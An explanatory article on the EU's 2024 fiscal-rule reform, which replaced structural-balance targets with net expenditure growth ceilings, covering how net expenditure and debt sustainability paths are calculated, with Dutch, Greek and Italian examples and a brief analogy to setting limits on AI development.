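# The EU's 2024 shift from deficit targets to net expenditure paths, and what it suggests for limits on AI

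## What did EU budget rules limit before 2024, and why did they change?

The Stability and Growth Pact is the set of laws that European Union (EU) countries use to limit one another's government borrowing. It dates from 1997, shortly before the launch of the euro, and its latest reform took effect in April 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, monitors national budgets under the pact and proposes what to do about them. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, takes most of the decisions, and the European Parliament helps write part of the law. Until 2024 the Commission and the Council judged a country's yearly budget mainly by an estimate of its underlying balance, but they now judge it by how fast the country's spending grows.

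### Deficits, debts and balances

A government's budget balance is its revenue minus its spending in a year, and a deficit is a negative balance. The debt ratio is everything the government owes divided by one year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces. The primary balance leaves out interest payments, to separate current budget choices from the cost of old borrowing. The structural balance leaves out one-off items and the estimated effect of the business cycle, and the structural primary balance leaves out interest as well.

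The correction for the business cycle caused much of the later trouble. In a recession tax revenue falls and unemployment benefits rise, so the deficit widens without any decision by the government. To remove that effect, economists estimate the output gap, the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce at normal capacity. They multiply it by a figure for how strongly the budget reacts:

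structural balance = budget balance − (sensitivity × output gap) − one-offs

Suppose a country has a deficit of 4% of GDP with no one-offs, its output is 2% below capacity, and its budget balance has a sensitivity of 0.5 to that gap. The slump accounts for one point of the deficit, so the structural deficit is 3%. If economists decide two years later that capacity was lower than they had thought, and that output had been right at it, the structural deficit for the same year becomes 4%, even though the government has done nothing different.

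### Why countries with one currency limit one another's borrowing

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set up a single monetary policy and left budgets to national governments. The European Fiscal Board's *Assessment of EU fiscal rules* (2019), a review by the EU's advisory panel on budget policy, describes two dangers in this. The first is that if public debts keep growing, the central bank may come under pressure to finance governments and then be unable to keep prices stable. The second is free-riding. When a country with its own currency borrows heavily, its central bank tends to raise interest rates to hold inflation down, so the country bears the cost. In a currency union, one country's borrowing has little effect on overall inflation, so the central bank reacts less. All members bear any rise in interest rates that follows, while the borrower keeps the whole benefit.

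The Treaty's drafters relied partly on markets to discourage large deficits. They ruled out bailouts between governments and barred the European Central Bank from financing deficits, expecting lenders to charge imprudent governments more. But before the 2008 financial crisis, governments with large deficits borrowed almost as cheaply as careful ones.

The other safeguard was a pair of reference values in the Treaty and its protocol, 3% of GDP for the yearly deficit and 60% of GDP for debt. Debt could exceed 60% if it was falling towards that level at a satisfactory pace. The 1997 pact turned these values into procedures with two "arms". Under the preventive arm, governments committed to budgets close to balance or in surplus over the medium term, and regularly submitted programmes showing how they would get there. The corrective arm is the excessive deficit procedure, which applies to countries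 that breach the deficit or debt criterion and in principle ends in fines.

### What the pact steered from year to year

In the early years, attention centred on the 3% deficit limit. When growth weakened after the dot-com boom, meeting the limit meant cutting budgets in a slump, and in 2003 ministers suspended the procedures against France and Germany. The European Court of Justice later overturned that decision. A 2005 reform made the structural balance, which adjusts for the business cycle, the main measure, to better reflect a government's own effort. Each country had a medium-term objective for its structural balance, and a country short of its objective had to improve the balance by a benchmark of 0.5% of GDP a year. From 2015 a matrix varied that figure between zero and 1%, depending on the state of the economy, the debt level and the risks to public finances.

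The Greek debt crisis led the EU to add more rules. Greece had planned a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for 2009, but in November 2010, after Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had gone through its accounts, it reported a deficit of 15.4%. A package of laws in 2011, the "six-pack", made sanctions harder to block, since a fine proposed by the Commission would go through unless a weighted majority of governments voted against it. The package also introduced an expenditure benchmark, which capped the growth of spending, excluding interest and adjusted for discretionary revenue measures (deliberate tax changes, counted by their estimated yield). This benchmark was the direct predecessor of the 2024 spending limit and was used alongside the structural balance for over a decade.

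The six-pack added a numerical rule for the pace of debt reduction, which the Treaty lacked. A country with debt above 60% of GDP had to cut the excess by an average of one twentieth a year, so countries with more debt had to make larger cuts. *Fiscal rules*, a Euronews report on the reform talks (Liboreiro and Chadwick, 2023), put Italy's debt at 147.3% of GDP in September 2022. At that level, one twentieth of the excess was more than four points of GDP a year.

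### The complaints

Critics objected above all that the main target kept changing as estimates were revised. In spring 2008, official estimates of underlying budget balances for 2007 looked healthy because the output-gap estimates had largely missed how overheated several economies were. The European Fiscal Board found that later estimates for the same year were markedly worse. By then, governments had lost the good years in which they could have built reserves. In its *Communication on orientations for a reform of the EU economic governance framework* (2022), the European Commission conceded that experience before and during the pandemic had confirmed how hard it is to base recommendations on unobservable indicators "subject to frequent revisions".

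Critics also complained that the rules led governments to tighten budgets in downturns and loosen them in recoveries, known as pro-cyclical policy. The European Fiscal Board estimated that deliberate budget policy in the euro area was pro-cyclical 63% of the time in 2011–2018, compared with 17% in 1999–2010. If those shares count single years, they represent about five of eight years and two of twelve, so the debt crisis strongly affects the comparison. Bond markets were also pressing governments to cut during the crisis, so the rules were not the only cause. Still, the 2011 reform was meant to make policy less pro-cyclical, and the Board concluded that it had not done so.

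The number of rules was also a problem. The two measures could give opposite results for the same budget, so officials added an "overall assessment" to decide which one to rely on. They also added a procedure for departing from the agreed output-gap method and, in 2017, a "margin of discretion" for countries with fragile recoveries, though growth turned out to be solid in the year it first applied. In *The implementation of the revamped European fiscal rules*, Gordo attributes the buildup to a belief that lawmakers could write down every special circumstance in advance, and identifies the error-prone structural balance as a main source of the complexity. Governments also learned to pick the least demanding of several overlapping targets.

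Compliance was weak, but averaged over all the numerical rules it rose from 57% before the crisis to 63% in 2011–2018. Compliance with the structural balance rule rose from 44% to 63%, while compliance with the debt rule fell from 83% to 59%, and the Commission kept finding "relevant factors" that excused the breaches. The average shortfall from the required structural improvement shrank from 1.1% to 0.6% of GDP a year, close to the 0.5% deviation that the rules tolerated. The European Fiscal Board suspected governments of planning to use the full tolerance. It also pointed out that by 2019 no country was in the excessive deficit procedure, for the first time since 2003, but a long recovery was much of the reason.

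The Board already wanted to replace the rules with a medium-term debt target, a single ceiling on net spending growth fixed for three years ahead, and an escape clause based on independent economic judgement. It did not expect quick agreement, because governments that had put off adjustment liked the existing, opaque procedures, and stricter governments feared that any rewriting would loosen the rules further.

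### From suspension to new rules

The Commission opened a public review of the rules in February 2020. When the pandemic arrived a month later, the EU activated the pact's general escape clause, which let governments depart from the normal budget requirements. The EU then extended the suspension to the end of 2023 because of the effects of Russia's war on Ukraine, according to European Newsroom's *Lindner on EU's debt rules*. By then debts had risen so far that returning to the old rules was hard to imagine. The Commission said highly indebted countries could not follow the one-twentieth rule, because cuts that fast would damage growth and so make the debt harder to manage.

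In November 2022, the Commission proposed that each government write a medium-term plan of at least four years. The Commission would work out how much budget adjustment the country needed, using its debt sustainability analysis, a projection of the country's debt under normal and adverse conditions. The government could spread that adjustment over up to three more years in return for reforms and investment. The plan would set yearly spending ceilings to achieve the adjustment, and the yearly check would use spending alone.

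Some governments thought it was risky to give one institution's model so much influence. Zettelmeyer (2023), an economist at the think tank Bruegel, described the main worry as too much Commission discretion, with room for "political games" through the debt analysis. That spring, the German government's *German technical non-paper following up on selected issues* (2023) called debt sustainability analysis unsuitable on its own because its results depend heavily on its assumptions. Germany proposed a simple expenditure rule, under which spending in high-debt countries would grow at least one percentage point more slowly than the economy's potential output. But it did not trust spending limits alone to reduce debt, so it also wanted debt ratios to fall every year, by at least one percentage point in high-debt countries and half a point in those with medium debt.

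The Dutch finance minister, Sigrid Kaag, backed a common benchmark without giving figures. Her ministry told Liboreiro and Chadwick that the plans would have to meet the benchmark in advance, whereas the one-twentieth rule had applied to results afterwards. The distinction mattered because a debt ratio can miss its target when growth or inflation is lower than expected, and a government would not be penalised for that under a test applied only to projections.

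The Commission published its legislative proposals on 26 April 2023, and negotiations lasted until the week before Christmas. France had by then given ground on the pace of debt reduction, its finance minister Bruno Le Maire said in Bloomberg's *France, Germany Divided as Time Running Out for EU Fiscal Revamp* (2023), but it wanted room for investment in countries with large deficits, which would have to improve their budgets by at least 0.5% of GDP a year. According to Bruegel's *Bringing the reform of European Union fiscal rules to a successful close*, a group led by France wanted to leave interest and green investment out of that minimum, at a time when French interest costs alone were set to rise by 0.2% to 0.3% of GDP each year. The group around Germany feared that debts would then fall too slowly.

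Le Maire and his German counterpart, Christian Lindner, reached a compromise on 19 December, and all 27 finance ministers accepted it the next day. It contains two numerical safeguards, one requiring a minimum average fall in the projected debt ratio and the other a margin below the 3% deficit limit. DW's *EU members strike deal on looser fiscal rules* (2023) presents these minimums as the condition for the German-led camp's consent and the looser framework as a win for the French-led camp. That seems fair, though Germany also made a concession, since it had asked for debt to actually fall every year and got a requirement that it be projected to fall on average at the time of planning.

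Council and Parliament negotiators agreed on a common text in February 2024. The Council adopted the legislation on 29 April, according to the Council of the EU's *Towards a reform of the economic governance framework*, and it entered into force the next day.

### What stayed and what changed

The 2024 reform kept the EU's deficit and debt limits of 3% and 60% of GDP, which are set in a Treaty protocol. The Commission uses them to decide which countries receive a reference trajectory, its own proposed spending path, and a deficit above 3% can still lead to the excessive deficit procedure. The Council also kept a requirement that countries in that procedure because of their deficits improve their structural balance by at least 0.5% of GDP a year.

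The European Parliament and Council of the EU's regulation *on the effective coordination of economic policies and on multilateral budgetary surveillance* (2024) makes net expenditure, roughly the spending that a government finances itself and can steer, the single indicator for setting policy from year to year. It is also the only indicator the Commission may use to assess whether a country has kept to its path. Drawing the path still requires contestable estimates of future debt and of how much adjustment it calls for. But a later revision of the output gap no longer changes what a government has to do in the middle of its plan.

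The 2024 change reflects the idea that a rule should limit something that those subject to it control. A government decides what it spends, but its structural balance depends partly on how economists later assess the business cycle. Developers of advanced AI similarly decide how much computing power to put into a model, but the risk that it will cause a catastrophe is an estimate that others can dispute or revise. Whether the same reasoning applies to them is an open question.

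## What is net expenditure, and how is it measured?

Net expenditure is everything a government spends in a year minus six items listed in Article 2(2) of the 2024 regulation: interest, discretionary revenue measures, spending on EU programmes that EU funds fully cover, national co-financing of EU programmes, the cyclical part of unemployment benefits, and one-offs and other temporary measures. In recital 13 of the preamble, the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that they wanted a single indicator to make the rules simpler and more transparent, and wanted it to exclude swings in spending "outside the direct control of the government". A recession should therefore leave net expenditure roughly unchanged, so governments can comply without cutting their budgets in a slump.

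### The six items

Net expenditure excludes interest payments because a government cannot choose them from year to year. They depend on market rates and on debts that earlier governments ran up.

Net expenditure excludes only part of the spending on unemployment benefits. When unemployment is above the level that economists consider normal, the Commission attributes the excess to the business cycle and subtracts the same share of benefit spending. Most of the cost of making benefits more generous therefore still counts. When unemployment is below normal, the correction adds to net expenditure.

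Net expenditure excludes spending on programmes covered by EU funds, because the EU pays for them. According to the European Commission's *Fiscal Statistical Tables* (2026), the background data for its spring assessments of national budgets, this spending affects neither the deficit nor the sustainability of the debt. Statisticians record a grant from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, as revenue at the same time as the spending it finances, even if the cash arrives in a different year.

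Co-financing is harder to justify on these grounds. The EU pays for part of a project on condition that the country pays the rest from national taxes or borrowing. The national share adds to the deficit like any other spending, and the government agreed to it. Giannakis, Koliousi and Rizopoulos (2025), in *Net nationally financed primary expenditure and Discretionary Revenue Measures*, a technical note from Greece's fiscal council, describe the purpose of the exclusion as protecting such spending. Without it, a government short of room under its ceiling might drop projects that the EU wants built. The exclusion replaced a concession in the 2011 expenditure benchmark, under which officials spread public investment over four years. Investment that a government finances entirely by itself now counts in full in the year of the spending. To keep the exclusion from growing, the Council of the European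 Union's *Specifications on the Implementation of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025), a code of conduct agreed by national and EU officials, limits it to contributions fixed in agreements with the EU.

Net expenditure excludes one-offs, such as Greece's compensation to farmers after Storm Daniel in 2023, because they do not change the budget for long. It also excludes one-off revenue, so a government cannot use the proceeds from selling a state-owned asset to make room for permanent spending.

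Discretionary revenue measures are the only one of the six items that involves revenue rather than spending. If a government raises a tax to pay for a new programme, the programme need not add to its borrowing, so the Commission subtracts the revenue from the tax from the growth in spending. If the government cuts a tax, the Commission adds the lost revenue.

### From spending to a growth rate

The ceilings apply to yearly growth in net expenditure, which the Commission calculates like this:

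growth = (spending after removals this year − yield of new tax measures − spending after removals last year) ÷ spending after removals last year

"Spending after removals" is total spending without the five spending items. The yield of new tax measures is the extra revenue they bring compared with the year before. According to the European Commission's *Fiscal Statistical Tables* (2025), tax measures enter the calculation at this second stage because officials estimate them as yearly changes, while the spending items are yearly totals. A permanent tax rise therefore allows more spending as its revenue increases, but no further increase in spending once the revenue has levelled off. When a temporary tax lapses, the lost revenue counts as a tax cut.

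Take an invented country with a GDP of €1,000 billion and these accounts, in billions of euros:

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Total government spending | 500 | 520 |
| Interest | −20 | −24 |
| Programmes covered by EU funds | −9 | −11 |
| National co-financing | −3 | −3 |
| Cyclical unemployment benefits | −2 | −1 |
| One-offs | −1 | −1 |
| Spending after removals | 465 | 480 |

Total spending grows by 4%, but part of the increase is interest and EU-funded spending. After the excluded items are removed, spending grows by 15, from 465 to 480, or 3.2%. If the government also raises a tax that yields 5, only 10 of the increase counts, and net expenditure grows by 2.2%. If it instead cuts a tax at a cost of 5, the increase is 20 and net expenditure grows by 4.3%. Under a 3% ceiling, only the budget with the tax rise would comply, although the government spends the same amount in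 all three cases.

The tax item can matter as much in practice. Giannakis and colleagues found that Greek spending after removals rose from €96.9 billion to €98.6 billion in 2024, or about 1.8%. New tax measures yielded an estimated €2.0 billion, more than the increase, so net expenditure fell by an estimated 0.3%. The Council had recommended growth of no more than 2.6%. For 2025, Giannakis and colleagues expected spending after removals to rise by €4.4 billion with no net yield from new tax measures, so net expenditure would grow by 4.5%, above the ceiling of 3.7%.

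### What the ceiling leaves free

The rule limits only the growth of spending that tax decisions do not match. A government may spend another €50 billion a year if it passes tax rises that bring in the same amount, and it may also cut both spending and taxes. The rule therefore does not limit the size of the state or the level of taxes. The Commission works out separately how much unmatched growth each country may have, which depends on the country's debt.

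Government spending across the EU rose from 48.9% of GDP in 2024 to 49.4% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026). Revenue also rose by half a percentage point, and the deficit stayed at 3.1%. These totals do not separate revenue due to tax decisions from revenue due to economic growth, but they show that the public sector grew without increasing the deficit, which the new rule permits.

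If tax laws stay the same, our invented country's ceiling does not rise when a boom brings in an extra €10 billion, and the country does not have to cut spending when a recession costs it €10 billion. Lawmakers intended this to leave room for stabilising the economy (recital 13). Governments might not use it that way, because the ceiling does not require them to save in good years beyond keeping to it. In the summary of *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026), the European Fiscal Board reports preliminary signs that some governments adjust their net expenditure upwards when growth beats expectations and downwards when it disappoints.

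A tax cut can also take a country over its ceiling while its budget is in good shape. In March 2026 the Board expected Portugal to deviate from its path, and attributed a large part of the projected deviation to revenue-reducing measures in 2024, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2026), a news agency report. Yet Portugal ended 2025 with a surplus of 0.7% of GDP, which would have raised no objection under a deficit rule.

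### How much of it is an estimate?

The Commission takes total spending, interest and spending covered by EU funds from final accounts that Eurostat has validated. The other items involve some estimation or judgement. Whether errors in them matter depends on their size relative to the Commission's thresholds for overshoots, which are 0.3% of GDP in one year and 0.6% accumulated over several. In the invented country, those are €3 billion and €6 billion.

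The cyclical part of unemployment benefits looks like the most worrying item, because it brings back the kind of estimate that discredited the structural balance. The formula is:

cyclical benefits = total benefits × (unemployment rate − structural rate) ÷ unemployment rate

The structural rate is the unemployment rate at which wage inflation would not accelerate. Nobody can observe it, so the Commission estimates it with the same agreed method it uses for the economy's potential output.

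A bad estimate does little damage, however. Suppose the invented country paid €10 billion in benefits last year, with unemployment at 7.5% and an estimated structural rate of 6%. One fifth of the benefits, €2 billion, was cyclical. This year unemployment is 6.75% and benefits are €9 billion, so €1 billion is cyclical. Economists then revise the structural rate to 6.75% for both years. The cyclical part falls to €1 billion last year and to zero this year, which raises spending after removals by €1 billion in each year, to €466 billion and €481 billion. Spending still grows by €15 billion, or 3.2%. A revision that affects two consecutive years equally barely changes the growth rate between them. The amounts are also small. Greece's cyclical benefits were about €0.2 billion in 2024, out of total spending of €114 billion. Under the old rules, by contrast, a revised estimate of capacity changed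 the adjustment to the whole budget balance.

The Commission uses its own classification principles to decide what counts as a temporary, one-off item. The amounts in the Greek case were again modest, at €0.3 billion in 2023 and €0.4 billion in 2024, or less than 0.2% of GDP each year. A large disaster or a costly court ruling would increase them.

When the regulation took effect in April 2024, Eurostat did not collect data on national co-financing of EU programmes, so recital 17 allowed governments to use estimates in the meantime. They based these on the minimum contributions that EU law required. Eurostat ran its first round of reporting in October 2024 and now updates the figures every spring and autumn, so recorded data have replaced the estimates.

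The tax measures are a more serious weakness. The yield of a tax change is the revenue collected minus what would have been collected without the change, and nobody observes the second figure. One of the Greek measures for 2024 linked shops' card terminals to the tax authority's digital records, to make it harder to hide sales. The estimated gain in value-added tax was €475 million. But receipts from that tax also depend on prices and on how much people buy, so anyone estimating the gain has to assume what receipts would have been without the measure.

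The published Greek figures are also coarse. Giannakis and colleagues list eleven measures or groups of measures, and nine of the amounts are almost exact multiples of €238 million, which is 0.1% of Greek GDP. The amounts seem to have started as percentages of GDP rounded to one decimal place. Rounding alone could make each one wrong by up to 0.05% of GDP. These errors will often cancel out, but a handful in the same direction would approach the 0.3% threshold.

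Greek officials and the Commission may hold more detailed figures, but outsiders cannot easily check them. After its assessments in May and November, the Commission gives national fiscal councils files with its calculation of net expenditure growth. The files do not break down the tax measures or the one-offs, so Giannakis and colleagues had to piece together examples from budget documents.

By December 2025, the Commission's database listed the yield of Greece's 2024 measures as €1.8 billion instead of €2.0 billion, following a reassessment in November. With the lower figure, Greek net expenditure fell by about 0.1% in 2024 instead of 0.3%. The difference is about 0.08% of GDP, a little over a quarter of the yearly threshold. The revision made no difference for Greece, which was far below its ceiling, but one of that size could matter for a country close to the limit.

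Almost all of the level of net expenditure comes from recorded accounts, but its growth can depend heavily on an estimate. Growth is a small difference between two large numbers, and the estimated tax yield is often about as large as that difference. In Greece, whether net expenditure had risen or fallen depended on that estimate.

The European Fiscal Board made a similar criticism in its March 2026 report. According to Lusa, the Board pointed out that the indicator relies on forecasts and estimates even once final spending data are in. It warned that differences between national and Commission figures, including those for tax measures, can significantly affect decisions about a country. It also called how the Commission assesses compliance "mechanical" and considered the resulting labels hard to interpret without further qualification.

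The Commission keeps its own estimates and discusses the differences with governments. The Council of the European Union's code confirms this arrangement and promises "a transparent dialogue". The European Commission's autumn 2025 tables list the tax measures that governments had reported, with a warning that the Commission's own forecast did not necessarily include the same measures or amounts. The Commission's figure prevails when the two disagree, because the Commission compares the ceiling with its own projection of net expenditure growth, according to its *Questions and answers on the 2026 European Semester Autumn Package*. This prevents a government from making room for more spending with an optimistic forecast of what a new tax will raise, but it also gives the Commission discretion over the item that most needs independent checking.

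### When the accounts themselves change

Statisticians revise recorded spending too. Governments report their accounts to Eurostat each April and October, and the European Commission's *quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2025* (2026) compares the two rounds. Between them, Croatia's 2024 budget balance improved by 0.4% of GDP. The balances of Czechia, Estonia, Portugal and Slovakia moved by 0.2%, and those of the other 22 countries by about 0.1% or less. Twelve balances worsened and seven improved. These figures are only a rough guide to errors in net expenditure, because many of the revisions came from new tax data, and net expenditure does not count ordinary tax receipts. Still, they suggest that for most countries, six months of revisions will not push net expenditure over the limit if it was comfortably below it.

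Disputes about how to record a transaction can involve larger sums. In October 2026 Eurostat expressed a reservation about Bulgaria's 2025 data because it had not agreed with the Bulgarian authorities on how to record some operations of the national road agency. Bulgaria counts them as affecting its 2025 deficit by 0.6% of GDP. In the invented country, removing spending of that size from this year's accounts would lower net expenditure growth from 3.2% to 1.9%.

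Measured spending can also jump when statisticians reclassify an organisation. If they move a state-owned company into the government sector, its costs count as government spending even though the government hasn't decided to spend more. The European Commission corrects the growth rate for such breaks, but it has no equivalent correction for an ordinary revision that changes one year's figure and not the adjacent year's. This matters most for the base year, the last year of actual data before a plan begins, because the path's cumulative growth rates start from it.

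### A ceiling in current prices

The ceilings are nominal, meaning that they include inflation. Parliaments approve budgets in euros rather than in inflation-adjusted amounts, and Giannakis and colleagues note that this makes nominal ceilings more transparent and easier to monitor. The Commission also does not have to choose a price index after the fact. But the amount of services a given ceiling can fund then depends on inflation. A ceiling of 3.5% allows real growth of about 1.5% if inflation is 2%, but requires a real cut of about 0.5% if inflation is 4%.

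The real growth a ceiling allows depends on the inflation forecast, as the Netherlands shows. In July 2026 the Council set the country a ceiling of 3.5% on net expenditure growth for 2027. By the autumn the Dutch government expected consumer prices to rise by 3.2% that year, while the Commission expected 2.9%, according to the European Commission's *Commission Opinion on the Draft Budgetary Plan of the Netherlands* (2026). The Commission considered the two forecasts broadly in line, but the ceiling allows real growth of about 0.6% on its forecast, twice the roughly 0.3% allowed on the Dutch one. The actual room also depends on public-sector pay and the prices of other things the government buys, which may not rise in line with consumer prices.

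Whether this is a fault depends on the source of the inflation. In an overheated economy, prices and tax receipts both rise while the ceiling stays fixed, so the government restrains demand at a sensible time. When imported energy becomes more expensive, the ceiling also tightens in real terms, but the government faces higher costs and households and firms are already under pressure. Inflation below forecast has the opposite effect and lets real spending grow faster than planned.

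In 2026 Europe had the second kind of inflation, after conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. The *European Fiscal Monitor Summer 2026* (2026), a survey of national budget watchdogs by the Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions, found that only 54% considered their government's short-term inflation forecast plausible, down from 78% in December 2025. They had more confidence in the forecasts of net expenditure itself. According to the report's draft, 17 out of 26 found the 2026 forecasts plausible. Fewer than half had the same confidence in the forecasts for later years.

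## How is each country's spending path worked out?

The Commission estimates the primary balance a country would need at the end of its adjustment for its debt to fall, or to stay below 60% of GDP, without further budget measures. It then spreads the necessary improvement over four to seven years and converts each year's share into a ceiling on net expenditure growth.

### The debt equation

Interest adds to a country's debt, growth enlarges the GDP that the debt is divided by, and a primary surplus pays some of the debt off:

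debt ratio = last year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth) − primary balance

The interest rate here is the average on all outstanding debt, and growth includes inflation. The equation leaves out transactions that change the debt without affecting the deficit, such as a government's purchase of shares. The Commission mostly assumes these are zero beyond the first two years.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Budgettair-structureel plan voor de middellange termijn 2026-2030* (2026), the current Dutch medium-term plan, puts Dutch debt at 46.8% of GDP at the start of 2027. For that year, it gives an average interest rate of 1.8%, economic growth of 4.0% in current prices, and a primary deficit of 0.7% of GDP. Interest and growth take the debt ratio to 46.8 × 1.018 ÷ 1.040 = 45.8%, and the primary deficit raises it to 46.5%. The ratio therefore falls over the year even though the government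 runs a deficit of 1.5% of GDP.

The gap between interest rates and growth matters more when debt is high. If interest rates rise by one percentage point relative to growth, debt of 45% of GDP grows by roughly an extra 0.45 points of GDP a year, and debt of 135% by an extra 1.35 points. A highly indebted country therefore needs a larger primary surplus to be as safe as a country with less debt.

Budget cuts also slow the economy at first. The Commission assumes that an adjustment of 1% of GDP lowers output by 0.75%. If debt is 135% of GDP, the smaller economy raises the debt-to-GDP ratio by about one percentage point, which cancels the direct saving in the first year. In the Commission's projections, output recovers within three years after the adjustment ends, but until then a government can do everything it promised and its debt ratio can still rise.

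### Testing whether debt will fall

The European Commission's *The DSA methodology in the new economic governance framework* (2024) describes the method for the first round of plans. The debt sustainability analysis starts from a baseline in which the government improves its structural primary balance by the same amount every year of the adjustment period, then keeps policy unchanged for ten years. During those ten years, spending changes only with the cost of an ageing population, and revenue stays roughly stable as a share of GDP. Interest rates and inflation move gradually towards what financial markets expect.

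In this baseline, debt has to be falling by the end of the adjustment and keep falling for the next ten years, or else stay below 60% of GDP. The deficit has to drop below 3% of GDP and remain there. The Commission then repeats the debt projection under three adverse scenarios, all of which begin after the adjustment ends:

- The structural primary balance worsens by 0.25% of GDP in each of two years and stays 0.5% lower.
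- The gap between the interest rate and growth widens by one point for good.
- Market interest rates rise by one point for a single year, plus an extra premium for countries with high debt.

Debt has to fall, or stay below 60%, in every one of them.

In the last test, the Commission runs 10,000 simulations of the country's debt, with random shocks to the budget, growth, interest rates and exchange rates based on how much these have varied in the past. In at least 70% of the simulations, debt must be lower five years after the adjustment than at the end of it. For an adjustment that ends in 2028, at least 7,000 of the simulated debt ratios for 2033 must be below the 2028 level.

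The EU therefore accepts up to a 30% chance, by the Commission's estimate, that debt will not fall. This number is not in the law. The European Parliament and Council of the EU require only that the risk be "sufficiently low", and the preamble refers to the Commission's method for the first plans. The Commission justifies the 70% threshold on the grounds that its regular debt reports already used it. It does not derive the figure from the costs of a debt crisis or of the cuts that would prevent one. Darvas, Huertas and colleagues (2025), in *What will it take to stabilise debt in advanced countries?*, also use a 70% probability in their estimates for the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

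The reliability of the 70% figure also depends on the simulations behind it. In *The Stochastic Simulations of the Commission's Debt Sustainability Analysis*, a discussion paper from the Commission's own economics department, Bec, Courtoy and colleagues (2025) point out that the simulations leave out the persistence of shocks, although bad years often come in a row. The simulations also draw shocks from a normal distribution, in which extreme events are very rare. Both simplifications probably make the range of possible debts too narrow. The Commission plans to correct them, which could change the adjustment it asks for in later plans even if a country's finances stay the same.

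A more basic assumption is that governments will keep their promises. The Commission's standard debt analysis includes a scenario in which a government returns to its past budget habits. The Commission dropped that scenario from the version used for the plans, reasoning that governments now commit themselves to a path. But a plan binds a government for only four or five years, while the projections cover 14 or 17 years. Of the adverse scenarios, only the half-point one includes budget slippage.

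### The two safeguards

The safeguards Germany and its allies obtained in 2023 can only increase the adjustment that the debt analysis requires. Under Article 7, projected debt must fall by an average of at least 1% of GDP a year while it is above 90% of GDP, and by at least 0.5% a year while it is between 60% and 90%. Under Article 8, a country must keep adjusting until its structural deficit is no more than 1.5% of GDP, half the Treaty limit. Until then, its structural primary balance must improve by 0.4% of GDP a year, or 0.25% if it has an extended adjustment period.

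The Commission illustrates Articles 7 and 8 with invented countries. In one, the debt analysis alone requires an improvement of 0.7% of GDP a year, but debt would then fall too slowly to satisfy Article 7, so the requirement rises to 0.8%. In another, the debt analysis requires 0.3% a year. Article 8 raises this to 0.4% for two years, until the structural deficit is small enough for the requirement to return to 0.3%. The excessive deficit procedure sets a separate minimum of 0.5% a year for countries with a deficit above 3% of GDP.

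Articles 7 and 8 add uniform numbers to a method that was supposed to fit each country. This makes the outcome less dependent on the random-shock test, as sceptics of the debt analysis wanted. However, Article 7 still relies on a debt projection, and Article 8 on an estimated structural balance.

### Four years or seven

The normal adjustment period is four years. A government can have up to three more if it commits to reforms and investments that, taken together, improve growth, strengthen public finances and serve common EU priorities such as energy security. It also has to keep nationally financed public investment from falling below its earlier level. If it does not carry out the promised reforms and investments, the Council can shorten the period, which makes the yearly adjustment steeper.

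Highly indebted countries may struggle to adjust even over seven years. Pench, in *How the new EU fiscal rules can succeed*, cites simulations in which about half a dozen countries would need to improve their balances by more than 0.5% of GDP a year for as long as seven years. He finds hardly any precedent for an effort of that length. He also points out that the total adjustment matters more for debt than its speed, since simulations suggest that a few extra years would barely change the debt's course. On that view, the extension does little harm if governments finish the adjustment.

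### From the balance to a spending ceiling

The debt analysis produces a required improvement in the structural primary balance, but the Council sets a ceiling on spending growth. The Commission converts one into the other with a formula that it already used under the old rules:

permitted growth = potential growth + inflation − (yearly improvement in the structural primary balance ÷ spending as a share of GDP)

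Potential growth is how fast the economy's normal capacity expands, and inflation is the rise in the price of everything the country produces (the GDP deflator). If tax laws stay the same, revenue roughly keeps pace with the economy, so spending that grows as fast as potential GDP in current prices leaves the structural primary balance unchanged. To improve the balance by 0.5% of GDP, the government has to spend 0.5% of GDP less than this growth would allow. The division converts this amount from a share of GDP into a share of spending.

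Take again the invented country with a GDP of €1,000 billion and spending of €480 billion after removals. With potential growth of 1% and inflation of 2%, spending could rise by 3%, or €14.4 billion, without changing the balance. An improvement of 0.5% of GDP takes away about €5 billion. That leaves €9.4 billion, or growth of about 2%:

1% + 2% − (0.5 ÷ 0.48)% ≈ 2%

The ceiling moves one for one with the estimate of potential growth. If economists estimate potential growth at 1.5% when it is really 1%, the ceiling becomes about 2.5%, and a government that spends up to it improves its balance by only 0.26% of GDP a year instead of 0.5%. After four years, the balance is about 1% of GDP worse than planned. Slower growth also raises the debt ratio through the debt equation. If economists instead underestimate potential growth by half a point, the ceiling is about 1.5% and the government has to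 improve its balance by 0.74% of GDP a year, much more than its debt requires.

An error in the inflation forecast moves the ceiling in the same way. Unlike the EU, the Netherlands adjusts its multi-year spending ceilings for wages and prices, so unexpected inflation can push a budget that meets the Dutch ceilings above the European one.

### Settling the path

If a country is above either Treaty limit, the Commission must send it a reference trajectory by 15 January of the year its new plan is due, along with the Commission's forecasts and the spreadsheets needed to reproduce the result. A country below both limits can instead ask for "technical information", which gives the structural primary balance that would keep it below them. Article 8 does not bind these countries.

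The government and the Commission then discuss the draft plan, which is normally due by 30 April. The government can propose a higher path than the reference trajectory if it backs the difference with "sound and data-driven economic arguments". The Commission assesses the plan within about six weeks, and the Council normally takes up to another six to set the path in a recommendation. If the Council finds that the plan breaks the rules, it asks for a new one. If the government does not send one within a month, or the new plan also breaks the rules, the Council will as a rule impose the Commission's trajectory.

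The Commission's numbers are the default, and a government that wants different ones has to argue for them. The first round started late because the law was new. Italy received its reference trajectory in June 2024, held talks with the Commission from July to September and submitted its plan in October. The Council set Italy's path in January 2025.

### A low-debt and a high-debt country

The Council set a new path for the Netherlands on 10 July 2026. The Dutch figures below come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation endorsing the national medium-term fiscal-structural plan of the Netherlands* (2026), and the Italian figures come from the European Commission's *Council Recommendation endorsing the national medium-term fiscal-structural plan of Italy* (2024). The averages cover the adjustment period.

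| | Netherlands | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Debt before the plan (% of GDP) | 44.4 | 135.8 |
| Adjustment period | 2026–2029 | 2025–2031 |
| Yearly improvement in structural primary balance (% of GDP) | about 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Average potential growth | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Average inflation | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Average ceiling | 3.7% | 1.5% |
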